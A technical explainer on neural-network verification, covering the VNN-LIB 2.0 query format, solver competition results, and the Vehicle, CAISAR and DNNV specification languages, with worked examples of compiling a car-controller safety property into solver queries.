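A working group formed in 2024 to write a Safety-Related Profile of ONNX, a subset with exact definitions for safety-critical systems. Roy and colleagues report that the group had announced no release date as of 2026. Jenn presented its first results in *W03.3 SONNX*, a talk at a 2026 design conference. Critical Software, a participating company, describes its contribution as formal definitions of operators and of the graphs built from them. The code accompanying *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* covers only a chosen subset of operators.

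### Network theories

Daggitt announced the new version in December 2025 in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, and Roy and colleagues published its theory the following May. Their main difficulty was ONNX, which has no formal semantics and keeps changing. An SMT-LIB query contains the whole problem, but the meaning of a VNN-LIB query depends on a model stored in a separate ONNX file.

Their solution is to define VNN-LIB relative to a "network theory", a list of everything the query language needs from a model format. (They write it Ψ, which has nothing to do with the system property Ψ.) Whoever fills in the list has to supply

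- the syntax: the numeric types, such as float32 and int32, and ways to represent tensors and models and to refer to the output of a node inside a model
- the typing rules: for example, that 1.1 is a valid float64 but not a valid int32, which tensors a model accepts and returns, and when two models have the same structure
- the semantics: the set of values each numeric type stands for, the mathematical function that a model computes, and the meaning of comparisons and arithmetic

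Each version of ONNX's operator set yields its own network theory. If a new version adds a numeric type, only the theory changes, not VNN-LIB. The solver reads the version from the model file, and at present it should report an error if a query involves files with different versions. Another model format, such as PyTorch's, could in principle replace ONNX.

Roy and colleagues define exactly what a query means, given the function that the model computes. They leave that function abstract, so to apply the definition to an ONNX model with a convolution, someone still has to write the function down.

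### Declaring a network

A version 2.0 query consists of a version number, one or more network declarations, and the assertions. A declaration gives the network a name and lists its inputs and outputs, each with a variable, a numeric type and a shape. A network can have several inputs and several outputs. Roy and colleagues give the example of a model that takes a photograph and ten numbers of metadata, and returns a bounding box and scores for 1,000 classes.

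The declaration is only an interface. The user links the name to an ONNX file when running the solver, and the solver matches inputs and outputs by order rather than by name. The query therefore still works if someone exports the model again with different input and output names. But if the new export swaps two inputs of the same type and shape, the query still passes the type checker even though it now describes a different property.

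A query can also constrain intermediate results. For example,

```
(declare-hidden Z float32 [1,128] "hidden")
```

introduces Z for a tensor of 128 numbers inside the network, which the model file calls "hidden". This is useful for reasoning about an encoder's output before the decoder reads it. Unlike inputs and outputs, a hidden tensor has to be identified by its name in the file, so renaming it breaks the query.

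### A monotonicity query with two copies

Suppose the house-price model from the first section reads three numbers, each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1: floor area, age and distance from the centre. The complete query for monotonicity in floor area is

```
(vnnlib-version 2.0)

(declare-network price
  (declare-input A float32 [1,3])
  (declare-output P float32 [1,1]))

(declare-network price_copy
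  (equal-to price)
  (declare-input B float32 [1,3])
  (declare-output Q float32 [1,1]))

(assert (and (>= A[0,0] 0.0) (<= A[0,0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= A[0,1] 0.0) (<= A[0,1] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= A[0,2] 0.0) (<= A[0,2] 1.0)))
(assert (<= B[0,0] 1.0))

(assert (> B[0,0] A[0,0]))
(assert (== B[0,1] A[0,1]))
(assert (== B[0,2] A[0,2]))

(assert (< Q[0,0] P[0,0]))
```

A and B are two houses, and P and Q are their predicted prices. Indices start at 0, so A[0,0] is the floor area of the first house. The middle group of assertions makes the second house larger and otherwise identical, and the last assertion makes it cheaper. "Unsatisfiable" means that the model is monotone in floor area over the whole range. Otherwise the solver returns values for A and B as a counterexample. (The underscore in `price_copy` matters. The published grammar allows only letters, digits and underscores in names,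 although one of the paper's own examples uses a hyphen.)

The meaning of the query is an existence claim. Writing f for the function that the model computes, the claim is

there exist A, B: the assertions all hold with P = f(A) and Q = f(B)

Roy and colleagues define a query as satisfiable if, given a model for each declared network, some choice of tensors for the declared inputs makes all the assertions true. The models and input tensors together determine all hidden and output values, and therefore whether each assertion is true or false.

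The line `(equal-to price)` requires both names to refer to the same model file. Two files that compute the same function don't qualify. The solver can then apply the bounds it has worked out for one copy to the other. Roy and colleagues expect this to improve efficiency drastically but give no measurements.

The `isomorphic-to` statement declares that two networks have the same structure and different weights, such as a model before and after retraining. A network declared equal or isomorphic to another can't itself serve as a reference, which rules out circular references. Roy and colleagues argue that this restriction doesn't reduce the language's expressive power, since equality and isomorphism are both transitive. A solver may still lose some information. Suppose a query compares the monotonicity of an old model and a retrained one, using two copies of each. If the first old copy is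 the reference, both retrained copies can be declared isomorphic to it, but then neither can be declared equal to the other.

### Types and real numbers

The type checker compares each index with the declared shape, so it rejects B[0,3] in the query above. It also requires both sides of a comparison to have the same numeric type. Version 2.0 does not convert between types, even to add a float16 to a float32, which would be harmless because every float16 value is also a float32 value. Constants take their type from the variables around them, so a comparison without variables, such as `(<= 0.0 1.0)`, has no type and is an error.

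This strictness causes a problem when `isomorphic-to` is used to compare a network with its quantised version. Quantisation replaces a network's numbers with coarser ones to make it smaller and faster. The two networks need matching shapes but not matching numeric types, so the checker accepts a float32 model alongside a version that returns 8-bit integers. But an assertion that compares their outputs directly mixes two types and fails the check. The specification writer can have the smaller model convert its result back to float32, or use the type `real`.

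Roy and colleagues introduced the `real` type because many existing solvers reason about exact real numbers. These solvers can be wrong about the network as it runs, but excluding them from the standard would have left out much of the field. The type lets the author of a query explicitly permit real-number reasoning. If one variable in a query has type `real`, all of them must, and type checking then ignores any numeric types in the model file. A float32 query doesn't include this permission, so a proof about real numbers doesn't answer it.

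The definition reuses the idea of a network theory. It replaces the numeric types in the theory for ONNX with the single type `real` and interprets each model as a function on real numbers. The syntax, typing rules and semantics of queries then apply unchanged.

Roy and colleagues also formalised the complete standard in Agda. This forces the syntax, types and semantics to be consistent with one another, and gives others a basis for machine-checked proofs about compilers and solvers. The parser that tools are expected to use is a separate C++ library with versions for Python and Julia.

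### Adoption through the competition

Solvers share a format mainly because of the competition, which has used VNN-LIB since its second edition and requires solvers to read benchmark files in that format. The competition adopted version 2.0 in its 2026 edition. All 24 benchmarks in the regular track came in both versions, and solvers could fall back to version 1.0 when they didn't support something in the newer one. Results in that track therefore don't show which solvers can handle the new features.

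Four benchmarks in the extended track existed only in version 2.0, each with 50 queries. Ladner and colleagues had not yet received descriptions of them, so the second column below is based on the benchmarks' names.

| Benchmark | Feature it appears to need | Queries solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| adaptive cruise control, nonlinear | products of variables | αβ-CROWN 50, Vibecheck 49, PyRAT 49, n2v 39, NNV 19 |
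| isomorphic ACAS Xu | two networks with the same structure | αβ-CROWN 50, PyRAT 40, Vibecheck 38, CORA 32 |
| monotonic ACAS Xu | two copies of one network | αβ-CROWN 50, Vibecheck 50, PyRAT 50, NNV 50, CORA 47 |
| smart turn, multimodal | several inputs | αβ-CROWN 50, Vibecheck 50 |

Six of the 13 solvers in the competition solved queries that only version 2.0 can express. One of them is Vibecheck, a newcomer that its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant. SobolBox still reads only version 1.0. Agate has its own parser, which did not support strict inequalities at the time and so would have failed on the house-price query. Marabou did not take part.

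The perfect scores on monotonic ACAS Xu are weaker evidence than they seem, because all 50 queries had counterexamples, and finding one is often much easier than proving that none exists. Isomorphic ACAS Xu is a better test of proofs about two networks. On that benchmark, αβ-CROWN proved 46 properties and PyRAT proved 40. The organisers want to move entirely to version 2.0 in 2027.

### What version 2.0 still lacks

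Assertions in version 2.0 still have no quantifiers. They also have no "not", only "and", "or" and comparisons, so the author has to negate a property by hand, down to each inequality. The faulty car query with two separate assertions is still as easy to write, and it passes the type checker.

The robustness query is hardly shorter. An index has to pick out a single number, so the author cannot constrain a whole image at once and still writes 1,568 bounds. The language also lacks reusable definitions and links to datasets, and its only arithmetic operations are addition, subtraction and multiplication. The proposers of a competition benchmark on power grids built sines and cosines into the network because VNN-LIB had none, and would have to do the same today.

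Version 2.0 also has no units or embedding functions. The type checker can confirm that 0.90625 is a valid float32 and that the car's network has two inputs, but it would also accept the mistaken limit of 0.825 from the previous section.

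## Writing the property in a higher-level specification language

The VNN-LIB query for the car contained the number 0.90625, but the file did not record that this stood for 3.25 metres. In the slides for a talk, Daggitt (2026) remarked of solver queries that "nobody wants to write these by hand". In a higher-level specification language, the writer gives the distance in metres and includes the conversion, and a compiler calculates the 0.90625. The writer can also state "for all" directly instead of negating the property by hand, define a concept once and reuse it, and refer to a file of test images without copying out their pixels.

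Working tools exist for three such languages: DNNP, CAISAR's language and Vehicle. Cordeiro and colleagues also mention NeSAL, which has no implementation.

### Refinement types, an earlier approach

An earlier idea was to use the type system of an existing programming language. A refinement type is an ordinary type with a condition attached, such as

x : ℝ{x > 0}

for the positive real numbers. F* and Liquid Haskell are functional languages whose type checkers prove such conditions by passing them to a general-purpose SMT solver. Komendantskaya, Kokke and Kienitz (2020), in *Continuous Verification of Machine Learning*, pointed out that local robustness already has this form. To claim that f gives the label ŷ to every input within ε of x̂ is to give f the type

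f : (x : ℝⁿ{‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε}) → (y : ℝ{y = ŷ})

The precondition refines the input type, the postcondition refines the output type, and type-checking the network proves the property. Kokke and colleagues wrote StarChild, an F* library in which the network and its property are both F* code.

The method fails on size. Komendantskaya and colleagues take a network that reads images of 28 by 28 pixels and has one hidden layer of 128 nodes and ten outputs. It has

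784 × 128 + 128 + 128 × 10 + 10 = 101,770

weights and biases. Each pixel feeds 128 hidden nodes, and each hidden node feeds ten outputs, so every input occurs at least 1,280 times in the formula. They expected this to overwhelm any SMT solver, although the network is small by the standards of machine learning. They give no timings, but general-purpose solvers also lack the special treatment of ReLUs that made Reluplex work. Activation functions that use exponentials are worse still. The only solver they knew to support such functions out of the box was MetiTarski, whose documentation offers "very little hope" beyond four or five continuous variables.

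Later languages kept the idea of a typed specification but used specialised solvers for the proof. Vehicle is also not embedded in a host language, and Daggitt and colleagues acknowledged in 2026 that this goes against the trend in verification. They argue that no proof assistant they know of can interface with the libraries people use for training, and that an implementation inside one proof assistant would be useless to the others. They add that machine-learning practitioners are more likely to install a Python package than to learn a proof assistant.

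### What DNNV, CAISAR and Vehicle are for

DNNV is a framework that provides a common front end for many solvers. Its language, DNNP, is embedded in Python, so a property file is Python code, and DNNV translates the property for whichever solver the user picks. A DNNP property normally sits inside a `Forall`, so Cordeiro and colleagues are too harsh when they describe the language as lacking quantifiers. They also say it lacks strong typing, which matters more. For example, NumPy, Python's usual array library, will add a list of 28 numbers to a 28 by 28 image by repeating the list in every row, without raising an error.

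CAISAR builds on WhyML, an established language for proving ordinary programs correct. WhyML is typed, and Cordeiro and colleagues classify it as first-order, meaning that its functions cannot take other functions as arguments. CAISAR adds types for vectors, networks and datasets, and compiles specifications to plain WhyML. These are then easy to translate to VNN-LIB, so one specification can be used with all the leading solvers. CAISAR can also use several solvers together, and a specification can refer to several networks.

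*The Vehicle Tutorial* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2023) lists four aims for Vehicle. Users should be able to write one specification for both training and verification, keep it independent of any machine-learning platform, state it in problem space, and export it to a proof assistant afterwards. Vehicle is a higher-order functional language with dependent types. Because it is higher-order, a definition of "safe output" could take the controller as an argument and apply to both an old network and its retrained successor.

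Vehicle also removes some of the bookkeeping from the house-price query. In VNN-LIB 2.0 the writer had to declare a second copy of the network, whereas in Vehicle it is enough to call the network twice:

```
@property
monotone : Bool
monotone = forall a b .
  validHouse a and validHouse b and
  b ! area > a ! area and
  b ! age == a ! age and
  b ! distance == a ! distance =>
    price b ! 0 >= price a ! 0
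```

Daggitt and colleagues, who develop the competing tool Vehicle, say that DNNV and CAISAR concentrate on making solvers interchangeable and do not solve the embedding gap. However, CAISAR users can at least write down a rescaling, because its specification language, WhyML, has functions. Vehicle adds a compiler designed to eliminate the problem-space variables from the query and to convert any counterexample back into problem-space units such as metres.

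### The car's property, line by line

The Vehicle specification begins with the types of the network's input and output:

```
type InputVector = Tensor Real [2]
currentSensor  = 0
previousSensor = 1

type OutputVector = Tensor Real [1]
velocity = 0
```

Later lines can use these names instead of bare numbers, as in `x ! currentSensor`, where `!` picks out an entry. Because the size is part of the type, changing the third line to `previousSensor = 2` produces an error before any solver runs.

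```
@network
controller : InputVector -> OutputVector
```

As in VNN-LIB 2.0, this declares only the interface of the bare network f, and the user supplies the ONNX file when running the tool.

```
normalise : InputVector -> InputVector
normalise x = foreach i . (x ! i + 4.0) / 8.0
```

This is the embedding function e. The `foreach` builds a new tensor entry by entry. Using `forall` here would cause a type error, because the body of a `forall` has to be true or false and the body here is a number.

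```
safeInput : InputVector -> Bool
safeInput x =
  -3.25 <= x ! currentSensor  <= 3.25 and
  -3.25 <= x ! previousSensor <= 3.25

safeOutput : InputVector -> Bool
safeOutput x =
  let v = controller (normalise x) ! velocity in
  let c = x ! currentSensor in
  let p = x ! previousSensor in
  -1.25 < v + 2 * c - p < 1.25
```

Here x holds the readings in metres, and only the network receives the rescaled values. The output needs no conversion, so v is u∘f∘e applied to x. An engineer can compare the last line with |v + 2c − p| < 1.25 symbol by symbol.

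```
@property
safe : Bool
safe = forall x . safeInput x => safeOutput x
```

The last declaration is the solution property Φ. Its `forall` ranges over infinitely many pairs of readings. `forall` can also range over the indices of a tensor, so the body of `safeInput` could be `forall i . -3.25 <= x ! i <= 3.25`.

Older Vehicle listings need some corrections. The one in Daggitt and colleagues declares `currentPosition` but uses `currentSensor`. It also types `safeOutput` as a function on outputs, so a tensor of size 2 is passed where the type requires size 1, and it uses `Rat` where the current language has `Real`. The language changes often. Vehicle's manual index lists eleven versions between July 2025 and June 2026, and the table of contents in its *Specification language* now also lists records, which are values with named fields.

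To verify the property with Marabou, the user types

```
vehicle verify \
  --specification car.vcl \
  --verifier Marabou \
  --network controller:controller.onnx \
  --property safe
```

or calls the equivalent Python function. Vehicle's *Verifying a specification* warns that the command loads the network from disk repeatedly and does not detect changes to the file while it runs. A training script should therefore never overwrite `controller.onnx` during verification.

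The tutorial for Vehicle goes through the same steps for property 3 of ACAS Xu, with a less uniform embedding function. It subtracts a mean from each measurement and divides by the measurement's range, so a distance of 1500 becomes (1500 − 19791.091) / 60261, about −0.30. On one of the networks the tool answers with a counterexample:

[1799.99, 0.057, 3.099997, 980, 960]

These values, rounded here, are a distance, two angles and two speeds, which an aviation engineer can picture, whereas −0.30 would mean nothing to them. The result doesn't contradict Reluplex's proofs for 42 networks, because this network is one of the three that Katz and colleagues excluded for this property. But the third number is slightly below 3.10, the lower limit in the precondition, probably because of rounding, so strictly speaking the property doesn't cover this encounter. It is worth substituting a counterexample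 back into the specification before retraining a network because of it.

### Image robustness in Vehicle and CAISAR

Cordeiro and colleagues print robustness specifications for the same image classifier in both languages. The Vehicle version, with the order of some arguments corrected and the types brought up to date, is

```
type Image = Tensor Real [28, 28]
type Label = Index 10

@network
mnist : Image -> Tensor Real [10]

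@parameter
epsilon : Real

validImage : Image -> Bool
validImage x = forall i j . 0 <= x ! i ! j <= 1

boundedByEpsilon : Image -> Bool
boundedByEpsilon x = forall i j . -epsilon <= x ! i ! j <= epsilon

advises : Image -> Label -> Bool
advises x i = forall j . j != i => mnist x ! i > mnist x ! j

robustAround : Image -> Label -> Bool
robustAround image label = forall perturbation .
  boundedByEpsilon perturbation and
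  validImage (image + perturbation) =>
    advises (image + perturbation) label

@parameter(infer=True)
n : Nat

@dataset
images : Tensor Real [n, 28, 28]

@dataset
labels : Tensor Label [n]

@property
robustness : Tensor Bool [n]
robustness = foreach i . robustAround (images ! i) (labels ! i)
```

Two lines replace the 1,568 bounds of the VNN-LIB file, and these lines do not depend on a particular image. The property is a tensor of n truth values, one per image.

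The central definition in CAISAR, slightly condensed and with some variables renamed, is

```
predicate robust (fb: Feature.bounds) (lb: Label.bounds)
                 (m: model) (eps: t)
                 (l: Label.t) (image: FeatureVector.t) =
  forall x: FeatureVector.t.
    has_length x (length image) ->
    FeatureVector.valid fb x ->
    bounded_by_epsilon (x - image) eps ->
    advises lb m x l
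```

The mathematics is the same, except that CAISAR's version ranges over the perturbed image `x` and recovers the perturbation by subtraction.

In the CAISAR version, the goal reads a network and a CSV file (a plain table of values), both named by constants in the specification, and sets ε to 0.01. The Vehicle version takes all three from the command line, so a user can try ε = 0.02 by changing the option to `--parameter epsilon:0.02`. Vehicle's datasets have to be in IDX, a simple binary format for arrays, so a user with CSV files has to convert them first. IDX was the only format that Vehicle's *Datasets* listed in August 2025.

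The number of images, n, is an inferable parameter. According to the Vehicle manual, the tool works it out from the data, and the user can't set it on the command line. Both datasets use the same n, so a file of 500 images with 499 labels is an error. But if the two files have the same length and list the images in different orders, everything still type-checks even though most of the labels are wrong.

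The larger difference is in the types. Suppose someone remembers that the highest digit is 9 and declares the network as

```
@network
mnist : Image -> Tensor Real [9]
```

A label has type `Index 10`, so it can be any integer from 0 to 9, but a tensor of size 9 can be indexed only from 0 to 8. Vehicle's type checker therefore rejects `mnist x ! i` in the definition of `advises`. In CAISAR, the range of the labels is an ordinary value, `{ lower = 0; upper = 9 }`, and does not affect their type. An image's length is not part of its type either, so CAISAR's definition needs a logical condition that `x` is as long as `image`. Without that condition, the definition would still be well typed but would range over vectors of every length. Cordeiro and colleagues, who include developers of both tools, name the lack of dependent types as a weakness of CAISAR.

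Both type systems separate images from labels. The printed Vehicle extract passes them in the wrong order in two places, an error that Vehicle's type checker would catch. Neither type system distinguishes a square image from the same image with its rows and columns swapped.

CAISAR's specification declares its numbers as 64-bit floats, whereas Vehicle's `Real` stands for exact real numbers. CAISAR's declaration is closer to how the network runs, but it doesn't change how a solver calculates.

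### Choosing a language

Published comparisons of these languages date from 2025, and some of the people who wrote them also wrote the tools. The comparisons are already out of date on Vehicle. Cordeiro and colleagues mention export only to Agda, but by August 2026 Daggitt and colleagues had added Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. The table uses the newer information for Vehicle and the 2025 descriptions for DNNV and CAISAR. A dash means the comparisons don't cover the point.

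| | DNNV (DNNP) | CAISAR | Vehicle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| quantifiers | `Forall` around a property | part of the language | `forall` and `exists`, also over indices and datasets |
| types | those of Python | first-order and polymorphic, without sizes | dependent, with sizes |
| several networks | — | yes | yes |
| datasets | — | yes, CSV in the example | yes, IDX |
| solvers | many | many, also in combination | Marabou, plus output in VNN-LIB |
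| training | no | no | loss functions for PyTorch |
| export to proof assistants | — | — | Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL, Imandra |
| conversions e and u | left to the user | the user can write them as functions | in the specification, and the compiler eliminates them |

For a single query about a small network, writing VNN-LIB by hand is still quickest. If the main question is which solver works best on a given network, DNNV and CAISAR are the natural choices, and CAISAR suits a team that already verifies its other software with WhyML. Vehicle suits properties stated in physical units, or those needed in a proof about the whole system, such as the car.

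The main drawback of Vehicle is its dependence on Marabou. Vehicle's tutorial describes VNN-LIB output as a step towards supporting more solvers, but Daggitt and colleagues still used Marabou in 2026. Vehicle can also verify only what Marabou can. A user can write "for every position there exists a correction", for example, but the compiler will return an error.

### Errors that still type-check

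Type checking catches shape errors in a specification but not errors in meaning, and a solver will prove an unintended property as readily as the intended one.

For example, the comments in the tutorial's ACAS Xu file give the wrong units. They say that distances are in metres and speeds in metres per second, but the numbers are those of Katz and colleagues, who used feet. A speed of 980 metres per second would be nearly three times the speed of sound. The tutorial's own result is unaffected, because the compiler ignores comments. But if a reader trusted them and converted the original limits of 1500 and 1800 feet into metres, the precondition would cover distances from 457 to 549, which the network would treat as feet. The proof would then be about a different set of encounters. Putting the unit in the name, as in `distanceInFeet`, helps a little, but it is better to evaluate the precondition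 by hand on a few encounters whose details someone knows independently.

Using the wrong unit can also make the precondition impossible to satisfy. Property 3 applies only when the intruder's heading is at least 3.10 radians, or about 177.6 degrees. If someone writes `x ! intruderHeading >= 177.6`, no input qualifies, because `validInput` limits headings to at most π. The property is then vacuously true for every network.

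To test for this, the writer can add a second property with the same precondition and the opposite conclusion. For the car it would be

```
@property
opposite : Bool
opposite = forall x . safeInput x => not (safeOutput x)
```

Any input that satisfies the precondition is a counterexample to either `safe` or `opposite`. If the solver proves both, there is no such input.

Quantifiers can lead to a similar mistake. `exists x . safeInput x => safeOutput x` is true for every network, because any reading outside the limits, such as 100 metres, satisfies it. The two parts need `and` after `exists`. The opposite mistake, `forall x . safeInput x and safeOutput x`, is easier to notice because it is false for every network.

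Small differences between comparisons are harder to notice. The tutorial defines the minimal score with `<`, so "clear of conflict" is minimal only if its score is strictly below all the others. In Katz and colleagues' query, a tie for the lowest score counts as a violation. A network that gives "clear of conflict" and "weak left" the same lowest score would therefore satisfy the tutorial's property but fail theirs. Which property is right depends on how the aircraft's software breaks ties.

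The embedding function needs the closest checking, because the specification contains only a copy of the conversion in the deployed program, and somebody may change one without the other. For example, the car's program might rescale from the range −5 to 5 metres while `normalise` still uses −4 to 4. The program then turns a reading of x metres into (x + 5)/10, which stands for 0.8x metres in the specification. A controller that aims exactly at the centre line according to the specification therefore makes only 80 per cent of the necessary correction. With a current reading of 3.25 and a previous one of 0, the forecast misses the centre by 1.3 metres, which breaks the limit of 1.25 even though the solver proved the property.

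The remedy is to run the deployed conversion and `normalise` on the same readings and compare the results. A reading of 0 can't reveal a difference, since both formulas turn it into 0.5. Both are straight lines, so if they agree at two different readings, say −4 and 4, they agree at every reading for that input.

A specification that omits the conversion also type-checks. In the car's specification, `controller x` is as well typed as `controller (normalise x)`, because `x` and `normalise x` are both tensors of two real numbers. The tutorial uses the type `UnnormalisedInput` for unconverted measurements, but defines it as another name for `Input`, so the checker treats the two as the same. A specification that swaps the two sensor readings type-checks too. A test can catch the swap only if the readings differ. For example, with a current reading of 1 and a previous reading of 0, the centring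 controller should return −2, but it returns 1 if the readings are swapped.

Many of these errors come to light if one tries the specification on networks with known behaviour before using it on a trained one. The centring controller p − 2c is easy to build by hand. In terms of the rescaled inputs it is

8·X1 − 16·X0 + 4

which is a single node without a ReLU. The solver should prove `safe` for it. It should still do so when the constant is 5.2, which puts the car 1.2 metres off centre, and should find a counterexample when the constant is 5.3. It should also reject a network that always returns 0, because such a car never steers. If that network passes, the precondition is probably empty. If the centring controller fails, the likely culprits are `normalise`, the order of the readings or a sign.

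## Compiling a specification into solver queries

The car's specification contains distances in metres, a "for all" and several definitions, none of which a solver accepts. *Efficient compilation of expressive problem space specifications to neural network solvers* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) describes how Vehicle's compiler turns such a specification into queries about the network's own inputs and outputs. In terms of the three lemmas, the compiler computes Ξ from Φ, e and u.

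In outline, the compiler simplifies the specification, replaces each call of the network with variables for its inputs and outputs, and solves for the variables in metres. Most of the difficulty comes from the range of specifications the language allows. A later revision of the paper, retitled *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*, handles tensors as well as vectors and sketches how to support more of the language.

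### Evaluating the definitions

The compiler first replaces names with their definitions and applies functions to their arguments. With c and p for the current and the previous reading, the property `safe` becomes

for all c, p: |c| ≤ 3.25 and |p| ≤ 3.25 ⇒ −1.25 < controller((c + 4)/8, (p + 4)/8) + 2c − p < 1.25

where |c| ≤ 3.25 is short for two inequalities. The names `normalise`, `safeInput` and `safeOutput` have disappeared. Quantifiers over finite ranges disappear too. For example, a `forall` over the ten labels of an image classifier turns into ten conditions joined by "and".

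Evaluation can get stuck when the compiler has to add up the entries of a vector that is a quantified variable or the output of a network, because the entries are unknown. Daggitt and colleagues prove that, once the finite quantifiers are gone, only three things can block evaluation of a true-or-false expression: a quantified vector, a conditional or a network call. The compiler replaces a quantified vector with a separate variable for each entry, and it has one step for handling conditionals and another for network calls.

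### Negating "for all"

A solver looks for one input, so the compiler replaces "for all" with "there exists … not" and records that it must reverse the solver's answer. It then moves the "not" inwards until none is left:

| Before | After |
| --- | --- |
| not (A ⇒ B) | A and not B |
| not (A and B) | not A or not B |
| not (a < b) | a ≥ b |
| not (a = b) | a < b or a > b |

(The code printed in the 2024 paper has ≤ and ≥ in the last row. That would be true of any two numbers, so it is presumably a slip.)

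For the car, the result is

there exist c, p: |c| ≤ 3.25 and |p| ≤ 3.25 and (controller(…) + 2c − p ≤ −1.25 or controller(…) + 2c − p ≥ 1.25)

### Naming the network's inputs and outputs

Solvers don't accept a network call inside an expression. The compiler therefore introduces variables X0 and X1 for the inputs of the network and Y0 for its output, puts Y0 where the call was, and adds the equations

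X0 = (c + 4)/8

X1 = (p + 4)/8

The compiler collects the equations in a list and joins them with "and" to the comparison that contained the call. It can't put them in place of the call, because an equation is true or false and the comparison needs a number there.

The compiler has to negate the specification before it names the inputs. Otherwise it would also negate the equations that define them, and the query would allow "X0 is not equal to (c + 4)/8". A solver could satisfy that with numbers unrelated to the readings.

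The same method works for nested calls. Suppose f takes one number, g takes two, and each returns one. Daggitt and colleagues give the property

```
forall a . g [0.5 + f [a] ! 0, g [0, a] ! 0] ! 0 >= 0
```

The compiler starts with the innermost calls:

| Call | Inputs | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `f [a]` | X0 = a | Y0 |
| `g [0, a]` | X1 = 0, X2 = a | Y1 |
| the outer `g` | X3 = 0.5 + Y0, X4 = Y1 | Y2 |

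The negated property is Y2 < 0. The compiler eliminates a, leaving only the equation X2 = X0 in its place. The query covers one copy of f and two copies of g.

### Removing conditionals

A user can put an `if` inside an arithmetic expression. Suppose, for illustration, that the car's steering can't make a correction of more than 6 metres per step, so the program uses

```
if y > 6 then 6 else y
```

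where y is the output of the network. One of the two comparisons in the negated property is then

(if y > 6 then 6 else y) + 2c − p ≤ −1.25

The compiler moves the `if` outwards until it surrounds the whole comparison, and then replaces it with an "or":

(y > 6 and 6 + 2c − p ≤ −1.25) or (y ≤ 6 and y + 2c − p ≤ −1.25)

This query reveals a fault in the design, as no network can satisfy the property with this steering. For readings c = −3.25 and p = 3.25, 2c − p is −9.75, so both branches leave the forecast at −3.75 or lower.

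The condition of an `if` can even contain a quantifier:

```
0.5 <= (if (forall a . f [a] ! 0 >= 1) then 0 else 1)
```

This looks like a comparison between two numbers. In the first branch, the comparison becomes 0.5 ≤ 0, which is false, so only the second branch can make it true. That leaves the compiler with "not for all a: f(a) ≥ 1", which is equivalent to "there exists a: f(a) < 1".

### Splitting into a tree of queries

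Most solvers accept only a list of constraints joined by "and", so the compiler has to split each "or" into separate queries. The car's property gives two queries, one for a forecast too far to one side and one for a forecast too far to the other. The car violates the property if either query is satisfiable.

A property can also combine several quantified statements, as in this example from Daggitt and colleagues, with the indexing filled in:

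```
(forall a . f [a] ! 0 > 0) or (exists b . f [b] ! 0 < -5)
```

The compiler keeps the outer "or" as the root of a tree. The left leaf holds the query f(a) ≤ 0, marked as negated, and the right leaf holds f(b) < −5, which needs no negation. The solver's two answers determine whether the property is true:

| f(a) ≤ 0 | f(b) < −5 | Property |
| --- | --- | --- |
| unsatisfiable | unsatisfiable | true |
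| satisfiable | satisfiable | true |
| satisfiable | unsatisfiable | false |

The fourth combination can't occur, because an output below −5 is also below 0.

Vehicle saves the tree to disk together with the queries, and a proof assistant can later refer to the saved results.

### Eliminating the readings in metres

The car's first query still has five variables: c, p, X0, X1 and Y0. To remove c and p, the compiler uses Gaussian elimination, the standard method of solving one equation for a variable and substituting the result everywhere else. The two equations give

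c = 8·X0 − 4

p = 8·X1 − 4

The limits on c become −3.25 ≤ 8·X0 − 4 ≤ 3.25, or 0.09375 ≤ X0 ≤ 0.90625, and the other substitutions likewise reproduce the numbers of the VNN-LIB query written by hand earlier. The Vehicle paper by Daggitt and colleagues prints the two queries that the compiler produces for Marabou. Both restrict x0 and x1 to the range from 0.09375 to 0.90625, and they differ only in the condition that involves the output:

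| Query | Condition | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| first | 16·x0 − 8·x1 + y0 ≤ 2.75 | the forecast is −1.25 metres or lower |
| second | 16·x0 − 8·x1 + y0 ≥ 5.25 | the forecast is 1.25 metres or higher |

The compiler writes the second condition with all its signs reversed. Together the two queries express Ξ, and this time no one had to calculate 0.90625.

Users don't normally see these files, but they can check them by running `vehicle compile` with the target `MarabouQueries`. According to Vehicle's manual, the command prints the queries to the screen if the user leaves out the `--output` option.

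### Turning a counterexample back into metres

Take a controller that always returns 0. The second query then asks for inputs with 16·x0 − 8·x1 ≥ 5.25. One solution is x0 = 0.90625 and x1 = 0.09375, for which the left side is 14.5 − 0.75 = 13.75. The compiler has kept the solved equations, and uses them to convert this solution back:

c = 8 × 0.90625 − 4 = 3.25

p = 8 × 0.09375 − 4 = −3.25

This conversion is called lifting. In metres, the car seems to have crossed from one edge of the road to the other in a single step, and the controller does not respond. The forecast position is 9.75 metres from the centre line.

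A solver may return any solution, and this one is extreme. The inputs x0 = x1 = 0.75 satisfy the same query and represent two readings of 2 metres. The car isn't moving sideways, but it is 2 metres off centre and the controller leaves it there. An engineer would learn more from this case. To get one like it, the engineer could verify a copy of the property that also requires the two readings to be within, say, half a metre of each other.

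For the centring controller, y0 = −16·x0 + 8·x1 + 4, the expression 16·x0 − 8·x1 + y0 equals 4 for all inputs. One query requires this value to be at most 2.75 and the other requires it to be at least 5.25, so both are unsatisfiable. The compiler then reverses the answer and reports that `safe` is true.

Lifting also multiplies rounding errors. The ACAS Xu counterexample in the previous section had a heading of 3.099997 radians, just below the limit of 3.10. If the solver's values are accurate to six decimal places, each can be off by 0.0000005. Multiplying by 2π, the range of the heading, gives an error of about 0.000003 radians, which would explain the discrepancy. The same rounding gives an error of up to 0.03 feet in the distance, which has a range of 60,261 feet.

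### When there are too few equations

The car example has one equation for each reading. If a network's input combines several quantities, there are fewer equations than variables, so Gaussian elimination can't remove all the variables.

Here is an invented example. Two objects are at positions a and b on a track, and the network f receives only the difference d = a − b. The property is

for all a, b: 0 ≤ a ≤ 10 and 2 ≤ b ≤ 5 ⇒ f(d) ≥ 0

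The negated property has the same limits on a and b, the equation d = a − b, and f(d) < 0. The compiler can solve the equation for b, which gives b = a − d. The limits on b then become limits on a, and a has to satisfy

0 ≤ a ≤ 10

d + 2 ≤ a ≤ d + 5

There is no equation left for a. The compiler now uses Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which works on inequalities. It relies on a simple fact: a number a that meets all the limits exists exactly when each lower limit is at most each upper limit. So the compiler can drop a and compare the limits with each other:

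| Lower limit | Upper limit | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | always true |
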